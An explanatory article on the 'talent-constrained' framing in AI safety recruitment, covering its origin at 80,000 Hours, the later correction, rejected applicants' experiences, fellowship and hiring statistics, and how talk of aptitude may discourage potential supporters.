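# The "Talent-Constrained" Framing in AI Safety Recruitment and Whether It Discourages Potential Allies

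## What does it mean to call AI safety "talent-constrained"?

AI safety is research, policy and advocacy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. People who recruit for it often describe the field as "talent-constrained", meaning that a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money does. The phrase began as career advice for a small circle of donors and graduates. It has since annoyed job applicants who heard that the field needed them and then could not get hired. Critics also think that constant talk of talent leads most listeners to think they have nothing to offer, and that the cause loses supporters as a result.

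Much of the early recruiting came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that supplied AI safety with many of its first recruits and much of its early money. The movement's best-known career adviser is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the rough number of hours in a working life. A notice of a grant from a large foundation, Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)*, describes its service as free career advice aimed at "talented young people" who want their careers to have social impact. (The foundation now calls itself Coefficient Giving.)

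Newcomers typically find AI safety through a university student group, an introductory course, a podcast or an online forum. They may then apply for one-to-one career advice or a fellowship, which is a fixed period of supervised work. People in the field call the organised side of this field-building, and 80,000 Hours plays a large part in it. In *Our mistakes*, a public list of its own errors, the organisation wrote that it seemed to be one of the largest routes into effective altruism. The terms it uses therefore reach many people, often without the definitions.

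### From funding gaps to talent gaps

Effective altruists first asked how to spend money well, which led to the movement's most distinctive career idea, "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In November 2015, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, tried to change the emphasis with *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He wrote that extra money buys substantial progress in some causes, but that in others the money is largely there already and the hard part is finding people with a specific set of skills. He called this a talent gap.

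AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Two research centres, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had raised large academic grants for safety research, and Todd thought they might fail to fill all the posts with talented researchers. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy added only $1 million because it judged that this was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but did not believe enough of them existed. He expected higher salaries to do little to fix this, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the subject. He also reported that some funders were holding money back because they doubted the research could make progress and were waiting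 for somebody to show that it could.

The argument rested on a forecast about donors. Open Philanthropy was then granting several tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. Todd estimated that it would have to grant well over $400 million a year to spend that down. He also expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold within a couple of years, as people starting lucrative careers began to donate. He saw nothing that would increase the number of capable workers as quickly. Three years later, in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), he dated the shift to 2014, when large funders began to arrive. Their money created a sudden demand for people in certain key positions, and the supply of qualified people could not catch up.

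Todd argued in 2015 that offering more money would not easily solve the shortage, because donors cannot easily supervise this kind of research. A donor could pay ordinary computer scientists who do not care about the risks of AI to study those risks, but the questions are vague, nobody can tell from day to day whether the work is going well, and the researchers themselves may struggle to guess which avenues matter. He concluded that, in practice, only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring. In a 2020 podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, his colleague Arden Koehler asked why a company like DeepMind could not solve the problem by spending more. Todd replied that money cannot suddenly make people care, and that fellowships and persuasion take years to work.

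Hiring costs even more when an organisation raises existing salaries to keep pay fair. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an employer has ten people on equal pay and must raise all salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. The raises add up to one full salary on top of the newcomer's own, so the eleventh person costs about twice what any colleague cost before. Higher pay may still work, and 80,000 Hours told organisations short of a particular role to consider it seriously.

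### Definitions

*Constraints on effective altruism*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, illustrates the idea with two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. The first has $5 million a year but has found nobody suitable in a year of hiring, so it is more talent-constrained. The second has under $1 million and has heard from several suitable people it cannot afford to employ, so it is more funding-constrained. Most real employers fall somewhere between the two.

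In 2015, Todd had offered a more exact definition that applied to a whole cause. A cause is constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. By this definition, a cause can be short only of particular types of talent, not of talent in general. The headline and most of the retellings did not specify the type.

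By 2018, 80,000 Hours and other organisations also used a narrower definition, which applies to a single employer. In this sense, an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. The definition concerns only people the organisation would hire. It doesn't specify how many such people exist or how likely an applicant is to be hired, so a student who takes "we are talent-constrained" to mean "you would probably get a job" is misreading it.

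The narrow definition has a flaw that 80,000 Hours conceded in a footnote. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and either hire would add $250,000 of value a year. (The footnote contrasts these two jobs, but the sums are invented.) If the operating officer could earn enough elsewhere to donate $200,000, taking the job adds $50,000 more than donating. If the organiser could donate only $10,000, taking the job adds $240,000 more. The definition therefore rates the second organisation as far more talent-constrained, although both lose the same amount while the job is unfilled.

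80,000 Hours also put the post on the EA Forum, where a commenter suggested dropping the comparison with donating and calling an organisation talent-constrained when it cannot easily hire the people it needs despite offering competitive pay. This is closer to what most people would take the words to mean, and it usefully excludes employers who pay badly and then complain of a shortage.

### The 2018 correction

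In the 2018 post, 80,000 Hours tried to clear up nine misconceptions about talent gaps, for which it accepted part of the blame. Its main point was that fields usually lack people with particular skills rather than "talent" in general. For AI, the post listed machine-learning researchers able to do field-defining work, operations people able to run a nonprofit of under 50 staff, policy experts who could work in influential government positions, and strategy researchers able to sort out confused questions in a field that has no settled methods yet. Most of these entries also require a real interest in the long-term risks of AI, and very few people fit any of them.

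Talent gaps often exist because few people fit the specific profile needed. The post therefore concluded that a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute, contrary to how many readers had understood the slogan. The old phrase was also misleading because when a field says it lacks talent and then rejects an applicant, people naturally infer that the applicant has none. 80,000 Hours replied that such people may be "extremely talented in other ways" but lack the characteristics that the job requires.

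Simple arithmetic supported the warning. A typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as average would accept between 3% and 30%, so even an employer desperate for staff could reject between 70% and 97% of the people who apply.

80,000 Hours suggested that organisations publish their ratios of applicants to hires so that people could plan. One reader of the EA Forum copy objected that such ratios are a poor measure of competitiveness, since a Walmart in Washington, DC, had an acceptance rate of about 2.6%. A low rate does show that most applicants will fail, but the reader is right that it doesn't show how good the competition is. 80,000 Hours also worried that people often rule themselves out of jobs they would have been good at, and said it did not know whether to encourage applications more or less.

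The post also argued that a talent shortage does not necessarily mean an organisation needs to hire. 80,000 Hours had asked organisations how much money they would want in exchange for losing a recent recruit, and they named large sums. But a hiring round takes staff time and carries risk, so an employer may value its existing staff highly and still have no good reason to look for more. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported that they were short of neither money nor skills. An organisation can instead be limited by management capacity or the lack of a good plan. 80,000 Hours later told its readers to rely less on the survey's figures for the value of recent hires.

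### The applicants

Some readers had already acted on the older message. In early 2019 a pseudonymous job-seeker posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the EA Forum. The job-seeker had applied for 20 positions in twelve months, at organisations concerned with the long-term future, building the EA movement or making grants, and had received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and employers paid for some of that time in only four of the 20 processes. The applicant had a strong CV, including eight peer-reviewed publications from student days and a rank of 16th among about 6,000 German medical students.

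To the author, the movement seemed to have begged for people and then explained that "we meant capable people. Not you," though the author stressed that nobody had literally said this. The author thought that knowing the odds better would have meant sending fewer applications and considering other careers sooner, or at least feeling less like a personal failure.

Given the 2018 arithmetic, twenty rejections in a row are unremarkable. If each application has a 3% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, 54% of people who make twenty applications will be rejected every time. With a 10% chance, 12% will be. Real outcomes are not independent, because employers looking at the same CV tend to agree, so long runs of rejections are more common than this calculation suggests.

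It is hard to say how many others had the same experience, partly because people with a grievance are more likely to write about it. The author knew several people with similar records who had failed at every attempt, but another applicant, replying to the post, had been rejected by Open Philanthropy and OpenAI and then got a place on a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. Few of the 20 jobs were AI safety jobs in a strict sense, though they attracted the same pool of applicants, who were following the same advice.

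The best-known version of this complaint is in Richard Ngo's *The career and the community* (2019). Ngo, who worked in AI safety, called "talent-constrained" a "very misleading phrase" and said it had left talented people, especially recent graduates, unable to find EA jobs and disillusioned with the movement. He did not estimate how many people were affected, and he warned that much of the essay was unsubstantiated. He argued that "skills-constrained" could also mislead, because people often gain influence through networks and credentials as much as through skill, and a graduate who focuses on the skill gap may neglect the other two.

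Ngo was more generous to 80,000 Hours than many critics. During his job search he had believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, but he could not remember reading that in any of its articles and had picked it up mostly from the students around him. Employers had reinforced the belief, since each has a reason to encourage as many applications as possible, and a large number of applications makes the jobs look more desirable and more exclusive. If he is right, a correction on the 80,000 Hours website will not reach the people who need it, because they did not get the idea there.

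A shortage can exist alongside many good applicants, as Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts shows. Luke Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* reports that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the foundation's aims. The foundation invited the best to a three-month paid trial, which 12 people accepted, and hired five people, one of them without a trial. Muehlhauser's main lesson was that the pool of talent was strong but the foundation's ability to assess and use it was weak. The work was poorly defined, there were almost no training materials, and in most cases the hiring committee could not judge a candidate well until about two months into the trial.

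Todd read the same episode differently in 2020. He said Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars and would presumably have hired more people if more had been able to start work without much training, so it was still short of such people. Both descriptions fit the facts. Whether an employer is short of trained researchers or of managers to train them is partly a choice of words, but the choice matters a good deal to rejected applicants, because only the first description attributes the problem to them.

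In the same conversation, Todd proposed dropping the term "talent constraints" altogether, but it is still in use. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) reported submitting about 25 applications since January of that year, for jobs that had each attracted hundreds of candidates, and asked whether the notion needed revisiting. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that even if the movement was not talent-constrained, the problems it worked on were. That may well be true, but a problem can need more people without there being jobs for them. In a similar exchange in February 2026, titled *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, the questioner wanted recruiters to say plainly that "a handful of elite roles exist" and that most people would have to help indirectly.

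### Shortage, threshold and verdict

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three kinds of statement as one. One is the shortage claim, that the field needs more people of some kind. 80,000 Hours makes this claim in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, under the heading "AI safety needs more skilled people", about people ranging from researchers to podcasters.

A threshold claim is a claim that only people above some level of ability can contribute. In early 2018, several leading figures in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that a would-be researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. By the end of that year, 80,000 Hours had relaxed this to the top ten in its published advice, but was still unsure of the right figure. Meanwhile, some people it had advised in 2017 were following older recommendations.

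Telling a particular person that they are, or probably are, below the level the work requires is a verdict on that person. An example is telling newcomers that they are not smart enough.

Saying that a field is short of people does not imply that only the exceptionally gifted can contribute. A rural hospital can be short of nurses without anyone believing this about nursing, and in 2015 Todd attributed the AI safety shortage to the years of training required and the small number of people interested. A high ability threshold doesn't necessarily create a shortage either, since leading orchestras have very high standards and plenty of violinists to choose from. Even someone who is sure of the threshold may be unable to tell who meets it. If Open Philanthropy needed two months of daily work to judge a candidate, a stranger at a student event is unlikely to manage it in a conversation.

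The claims do lend each other some support. When a field has money but cannot fill its posts, a high threshold is one plausible explanation, as 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2018. Speakers also conflate the claims. Todd said of technical AI safety research in 2020 that "anyone above that threshold can usually get a job". Rejected applicants can conclude from this, without being told, that they are probably below the threshold. They may be wrong, because an employer that has no time to train people will also turn away some who could have done the work.

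The thresholds quoted here all concern paid work, mostly research. They do not apply to allies, who support the cause by voting, donating, volunteering, protesting or speaking for it. The 2018 post listed eight things a field might be short of, including funding, political capital, and "awareness & support", meaning how many people know and care about the issue and how influential they are. A recruiter can consistently believe that only a few hundred people alive could do first-rate alignment research and that the field badly needs several million more voters who care about AI safety. No definition of "talent-constrained" can settle the psychological question of whether a listener who hears mostly about the few hundred will still feel invited to join the several million.

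## Which people is AI safety short of now?

In 2026, AI safety employers have plenty of applicants for junior research posts but struggle to find experienced people who can supervise research, run organisations or decide on grants. Few employers publish hiring figures, though, and most of the evidence comes from organisations that train recruits or from the foundation that pays for much of the training.

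### How many people work in the field

The most detailed recent estimate, from September 2025, is that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety: 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author found 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations using Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and guessed how many staff at each worked on AI safety. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400 people.

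The count is too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many academics do safety research without calling it that. But someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) estimates the total at "roughly 1,100 to a few thousand", which is probably as precise as anyone can be at the moment.

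More than 20 research fellowships together expect between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice the rough total for the whole workforce in the 2025 count. In that count, technical staff numbers were growing by about 21% a year. If the entire field grew at that rate, it would add roughly 230 posts a year, or one for every nine to eleven fellows. Fellows' real odds of finding a post are better, because staff leave and employers replace them, some fellows are still students, and others find work at places the count missed. Some people also do several fellowships. In a tally of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine programmes, 21.5% had done at least one other. But the gap between fellows and posts is still hard to reconcile with a general shortage of junior researchers.

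### The generalist gap

In April 2026 two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, argued that the largest gap was in generalists. They meant people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants or start organisations, as opposed to doing research. They based this on two years of running training programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. The roles those leaders found hardest to fill were:

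- generalists who can run many kinds of non-research project, such as programme managers, recruiters and grantmakers
- founders, both of research organisations and of other kinds
- communications specialists who can explain research and policy
- chiefs of staff, who take work off a senior leader's hands
- senior operations people who also know a subject such as cybersecurity or policy

Kairos and Constellation's best evidence is the number of qualified applicants for each job. They reported that a research post often attracts dozens. A non-research post may attract hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer come from people who meet the core requirements of general competence, good knowledge of AI safety and strong commitment to its aims. The last two requirements have little to do with talent in the ordinary sense. Kairos and Constellation made an exception for finance, law and human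 resources, where an employer can usually hire an experienced professional who knows nothing about AI safety.

They contrasted the 2,000 or more research fellows with about 300 people on roughly seven non-research fellowships. But they also estimated that a few thousand people work in the field as researchers and only a few hundred in the other roles, so the number of trainees per existing worker is about the same for both groups. Their argument therefore depends on the vacancies, and their evidence for those was their own experience and anecdotes from employers. The two organisations were also launching a programme, and the same announcement invited applications for it. This was the Generator Residency, a three-month course for 15 to 30 generalists.

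Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, mostly agrees with them. It isn't fully independent confirmation. Żurek was on a fellowship run by Constellation, had been in the field for four months, and warned that a handful of organisations had produced most of her material. Her review is more useful for its detail on particular jobs:

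- **Technical research.** Programmes supply many junior researchers, but senior researchers and research managers are scarce. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, and very few programmes teach them.
- **Policy.** Employers seem to want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Żurek was least sure of this category, because policy organisations publish almost nothing about their hiring needs.
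- **Grantmaking.** Between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they leave promising proposals unfunded because they lack the time to assess them.
- **Founders.** Żurek guessed that the field could use more of them but found no solid evidence of a shortage.

### One fellowship's applicants

MATS is a research fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with about 100 mentors. In its advertisement for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS called AI risk one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problems" and said that ambitious people from many backgrounds could contribute. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the application data, follows the 2,203 people who applied.

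| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got as far as a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screen and scored the applications at the second stage, so nearly 1,400 people had dropped out before any mentor reviewed their applications. Mentors later ranked 63 people who then went on a waiting list, half the number who received offers.

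An offer rate of 5.7% is fairly high for the field. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says that programmes like its own accept 1% to 5%. Żurek found many with rates below 3%. She also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that selectors' standards as well as limited places keep people out.

Applying takes a lot of work. One unsuccessful applicant to an earlier MATS cohort recorded spending 22 hours in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025): four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. If the 519 people who reached a work test or interview in summer 2026 each spent as long, the total was about 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

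Their applications were also a poor guide to how well they would do. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a wider analysis from the same project, found that the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Coding test scores predicted who got in, but not mentors' ratings of them afterwards. These comparisons cover only admitted applicants, who differ from one another less than applicants in general do, so they can't show that the rejected applicants would have done equally well. They do suggest that a rejection near the cut-off is weak evidence about an applicant's ability.

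MATS (2026) reports that 80% of the fellows who finished its program before 2025 work in AI safety or security. If the same proportion of the summer 2026 cohort goes on to work in the field, and everyone offered a place accepts, about 100 of the 2,203 applicants will enter by this route. That is fewer than one in twenty, though some of the others will enter the field another way.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni had 123 respondents, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026) warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer it. The employment figures are also inconsistent. The table puts 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text below it gives 50% to 80% or more. Asked what they had gained, 32 respondents credited MATS with better skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 24 with professional contacts. A stronger CV and better contacts help a fellow win a job, but they don't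 increase the number of jobs.

### Why employers turn so many people away

Late in 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a major obstacle was the lack of senior people to supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so even an organisation with money to spare will hire only people who can work almost unsupervised from the start. Juniors who can't get hired don't gain the experience they need to become supervisors, so the shortage persists.

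It also makes employers cautious about whom they trust. Teichman found that having worked directly with the employer, or with a colleague whose judgment the employer knew, helped a candidate most. Generic academic references counted for little, because professors tend to describe all their students as brilliant. Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or only did well under close supervision. A few of the larger organisations had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

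AI is raising the standard for juniors. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by a model, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Although MATS has an interest in what employers say about training, this finding is more believable because it is inconvenient for MATS, which mainly trains early-career researchers.

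For generalists, the difficulty starts earlier. In *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, Christopher Clay (2025) described finishing a selective pre-university fellowship, expecting the next step to be fairly easy, and then applying to other programmes for six months without success. He wrote that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, although people in the field broadly agree that research is not its most neglected kind of work. A would-be researcher can take an introductory course, then a technical bootcamp, then a fellowship, while a would-be programme manager typically runs a student group and hopes to be noticed. Employers do not want to give critical operations jobs to untested people, who have few places to prove themselves. MATS has begun to respond with a founding and field-building track in its autumn 2026 cohort.

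One unfilled post can also prevent an organisation from filling others. Żurek gives the example of a head of operations, who might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Employers want someone who is both experienced and committed to the cause, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with no particular interest in AI safety. Policy jobs also have requirements unrelated to ability, such as living in Washington or Brussels, holding the right citizenship or getting a security clearance.

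Most of these explanations imply that the field should spend more on training and recruitment, and the largest funder agrees. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal argued that many of the people research and policy organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining field-building organisations. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and funds MATS, BlueDot Impact (which runs introductory courses), Constellation and 80,000 Hours. Żurek thinks the foundation probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. One foundation therefore pays for much of the training and for several of the organisations that report how much training the field needs. Those reports may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from unconnected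 employers.

### Experienced people who try to move in

If senior people are scarce, an applicant with 15 years of management experience should be in demand. Two people trying to enter the field, one from operations and one from technology, looked into this through two rounds of interviews in 2026. In the first round, they approached about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written answer, mostly from field-building and governance groups. In the second, they interviewed 18 experienced professionals moving into the field and seven leaders and recruiters. They then sorted the responses into themes.

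In the first round, a personal connection was the most reliable way into a non-research job. Employers disagreed about whether to look first for commitment to the cause or for professional competence. One small research organisation said it had no real shortage, since a referral had recently solved its operations problem. Another employer had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made a large difference. A reader who used to run AI safety field-building in Australia and New Zealand doubted that most people could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring.

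The professionals in the second round had 15 years of experience on average, in fields including law, technology, government and healthcare. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to move into AI safety. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had started their own projects.

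Employers also complained that some applicants had used AI to tailor a CV so closely to the job that it could not be genuine, and then could not discuss their supposed experience on a call. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled.

These interviews can't show how common any of this is. Most of the professionals came forward because of the first article, which was about how hard the move is, and the interviewers did not separate people who had made the move from those still trying. The interviewers also hoped to design a programme to fix the problem.

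A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, replied that several people had called former government employees a poor fit because they were "too rigid and rule-bound". The reader objected that public health workers constantly have to act on new problems with too little information and money. That view is especially odd because Teichman's interviewees had just named direct government experience as one of the main things policy candidates lacked.

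A freelance web designer describes a similar effort in *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026). Over six months, the designer took courses, attended events, and redesigned one organisation's website and part of another's without pay. By June, the designer had promising leads but no paid contract. Advisers had repeatedly recommended writing in public to demonstrate commitment. Someone trying to hire generalists replied that showing success at the job itself was usually better.

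### Do hundreds of applicants mean there is no shortage?

Another reader of the designer's account wrote that employers can make such demands because there is "too much supply and not enough money and demand". The questioner in the February 2026 exchange about 80,000 Hours also suspected that organisations with hundreds of elite applicants per job already have the staff they need. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills and knowledge of the field that a job needs, much as the organisation's 2018 correction said. The manager added that employers may have too few managers to take on more people, and that many useful jobs are outside the very competitive EA organisations.

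The questioner answered that this is how any competitive job market works. An employer with 300 good applicants chooses the one who needs the least help and describes the rest as not quite right, even those who would be excellent after a few months of training. When technology companies really were desperate for staff during the pandemic, they hired imperfect candidates and trained them. The questioner asked why AI safety organisations don't spend their money on managers if they lack them.

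Many technology companies laid off large numbers of the people they had hired quickly, which weakens the comparison with them. The question about managers is harder to answer. Some funders have grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Żurek guesses that growing faster might have lowered the quality of their work. Lack of money may limit other employers, as it does many grassroots groups.

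Some people in the field also think it is useful for entry to be difficult. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends inviting accomplished professionals to short workshops and then helping them change career. One commenter on it argued that obstacles select for committed people, but acknowledged that family responsibilities can stop a committed person too. That exception is serious for a field short of senior people, who are more likely than students to have children and a mortgage.

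Measuring the shortage requires a count of suitable applicants rather than of all applications, particularly now that AI has made it so easy to apply. Employers' counts conflict. Kairos and Constellation put the number at zero to five for a typical non-research post. A hiring manager in the second round of interviews routinely saw at least 20 candidates who looked ready to advance, and another organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects job. The low and high counts may both be accurate, because an employer who counts people with the right professional experience may find 20, while one who also requires detailed knowledge of AI risk may find none. The size of the shortage then depends on whether a competent outsider needs weeks or years to acquire that knowledge. The interviewers found no systematic test of this, but employers could run one by hiring some outsiders and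 comparing their later performance with that of insiders.

Where suitable people exist, part of the problem is matching them to jobs. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* attributes skilled people's lack of posts to a "marketplace failure" rather than to faults in the candidates. Some remedies would take little effort. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template rejection letters that direct applicants to other opportunities, and Żurek suggests that programmes let applicants whom another programme narrowly rejected skip the first round.

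Employers may also be searching too narrowly. Żurek wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, apart from EA organisers. When a reader questioned this, Żurek conceded that such people exist but said they are hard to find, partly because their job titles probably don't include the word "fieldbuilding". A second reader disagreed, citing the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that was founded 130 years ago and has about four million members. The reader said that tens of thousands of people do this kind of work in environmental, labour, religious and other movements, and that many of their networks are on platforms like LinkedIn.

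## How could talk of aptitude drive away allies?

Most of AI safety's potential allies will never apply for a job in it, so its hiring standards don't affect them. Critics of the field's recruiting think its talk about ability puts these people off anyway. Their argument has four steps:

1. People hear that only the exceptionally able can help.
2. They judge themselves to be below that level, or somebody in the field tells them that they are.
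3. They conclude that the cause does not want them, and not merely that one kind of job doesn't suit them.
4. They withhold support they could have given, such as a donation, a vote or an afternoon at a protest.

Any of these steps can fail. A teacher might hear that AI safety research takes a genius and not believe it. She might believe it, decide that research isn't for her, and feel no more rejected than she does by professional football. Or she might feel snubbed and still vote for a candidate who wants to regulate AI. Suppose, for illustration, that half the people a recruiter reaches hear the discouraging message, and that half of those remaining drop out at each of the three later steps. One in sixteen would then withhold support. That loss would matter to a campaign that needs millions of supporters, but it is only an eighth of the number who heard the message.

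Each step also needs its own kind of evidence. Finding out what people hear would require asking newcomers, soon after their first contact with the field, who they think can contribute. Finding out whether newcomers underrate themselves would require comparing their estimates with their later performance. Showing that they feel unwanted would require asking about the job and the cause separately. Showing that they withhold support would require recording what they do and comparing them with similar people who never heard the message. Most of the available evidence is personal testimony from would-be researchers about what they heard and how they judged themselves. A few surveys of effective altruists provide some evidence about who leaves.

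### What newcomers hear

The angriest version of the complaint is *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. It was written by someone who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The writer had just read another post, about how some researchers might do more good by "buying time", or delaying dangerous AI, and took from it the rule that "you're an X% researcher, and if X>Y, then you should stay in alignment", while anyone below Y should do something else.

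The author answered that people get better at things. Someone who has worked on alignment for a year has almost certainly not tried every way to improve, so nobody should be confident about how good that person will become. The author complained that people in the field treat ability as fixed and easy to measure, and guessed that constant hints of not being good enough cause much of the burnout there.

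Readers found weak points in this. One noted that the earlier post had not told bad researchers to stop and had also recommended some technical research. Another disputed the author's claim that no other productive community treats people this way, saying that medicine drops students who fail organic chemistry, score badly on the admissions test or can't get an internship. A third wanted reasons, writing in effect that it is unpleasant to hear you aren't good enough, but if it's true, your efforts won't help to solve alignment, however kindly people treat you. The author accepted this as fair criticism and made a narrower claim instead, that effective altruists are "severely overconfident" about their ability to gauge people's potential.

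The comparison with medicine holds for selection, but AI safety may be unusual in how openly people talk about intelligence. A medical school that rejects an applicant for a low score doesn't usually tell her that she probably isn't smart enough to be a doctor. One commenter had heard more explicit remarks about not being smart enough in AI safety than in any other community they had belonged to, including other very selective ones.

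The habit may also be fairly local. A commenter from Germany had not been aware of it, at least not explicitly, and thought distance was the most likely reason. But people can get the same idea from reading. Another commenter felt "obviously unqualified" for alignment work after reading 80,000 Hours in 2017, and was glad to have ignored the feeling. A critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, suspected that the writings of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky have this effect. Yudkowsky used Einstein as an example, and the critic guessed that other readers might conclude they should keep out unless they could solve the whole problem in a paper or two.

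One EA Forum writer objected to the word "genius" and said that some organisations, programme managers and coaches pay too much attention to it when they recruit or encourage researchers. The writer argued that nobody has clear criteria for genius, and that the person judging probably isn't a genius. Someone judging from a conversation may also mistake nerves, social anxiety or an unfamiliar way of talking for a lack of ability. The writer also argued that most discoveries build on small advances. Little-known figures such as John Nicholson and Anton van den Broek each published an idea or two about the structure of the atom, and these helped Niels Bohr reach his breakthrough even though not all of them were correct. The writer wanted recruiters to look for persistence, honesty, curiosity and the ability to work with others, and to make room for engineers who don't theorise and theorists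 who can't code.

A commenter asked for examples of valuable AI safety research by people who were far from geniuses. Another reader thought the request unfair because answering it would mean publicly calling a working researcher ordinary. The writer declined to name anybody, saying any such judgment would be subjective. The refusal is understandable, but it leaves the essay's main claim without evidence from AI safety itself. Bohr's predecessors show that modest or mistaken work can be useful in physics, but a sceptic could reply that AI safety has fewer settled results for modest work to build on. The essay is also entirely about who should do research. A reader convinced by it would think better of her chances as a researcher, but she wouldn't learn how to help if she didn't want to be one.

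### How reliable are the judgments?

A commenter on the 2022 post recalls attending a 2015 workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. A senior member of the community said there that the commenter was probably not smart enough to work on alignment, because the commenter had avoided maths at school and never done it competitively. By then the commenter had been studying maths and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months, and found the remark "incredibly disheartening". Other senior people told the commenter to keep trying, and in 2017 the person who made the remark admitted that it was wrong.

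The commenter was almost certainly Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC on LessWrong), who tells the same story in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) and says there that the judge was the workshop's organiser. Chan has since worked at the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and METR, and now works at Cal OES, California's emergency services office.

Chan argues more broadly that every common way of judging newcomers is unreliable, and that newcomers take the results too seriously. Berkeley expects first-round reviewers for its AI doctoral programme to spend only about ten minutes on each application. Some people interview badly at eight in the morning. A senior researcher who is curt at a conference may be shy, busy or having a bad day. A senior researcher who tells a student that they probably won't become a great researcher may be describing the odds for anyone, which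 reveals very little about that student.

An anonymous senior researcher sent Chan data that support his argument. The researcher listed 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when they met, all before 2021, and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. The average rating rose by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. Since most ratings lay between 5 and 8, this means individual ratings changed a lot. The two people now rated highest had once seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, so hindsight may have made those first impressions look more accurate than they were.

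People judge themselves harshly too, and Chan thinks this holds them back more than anything others say. Beth Barnes, who was running a project to evaluate AI models when Chan wrote, told him that she had once spent most of a summer internship stuck on a bug she had created, and had concluded that she wasn't a good fit for technical research. She also came close to a panic attack when a friend gave her a practice coding interview.

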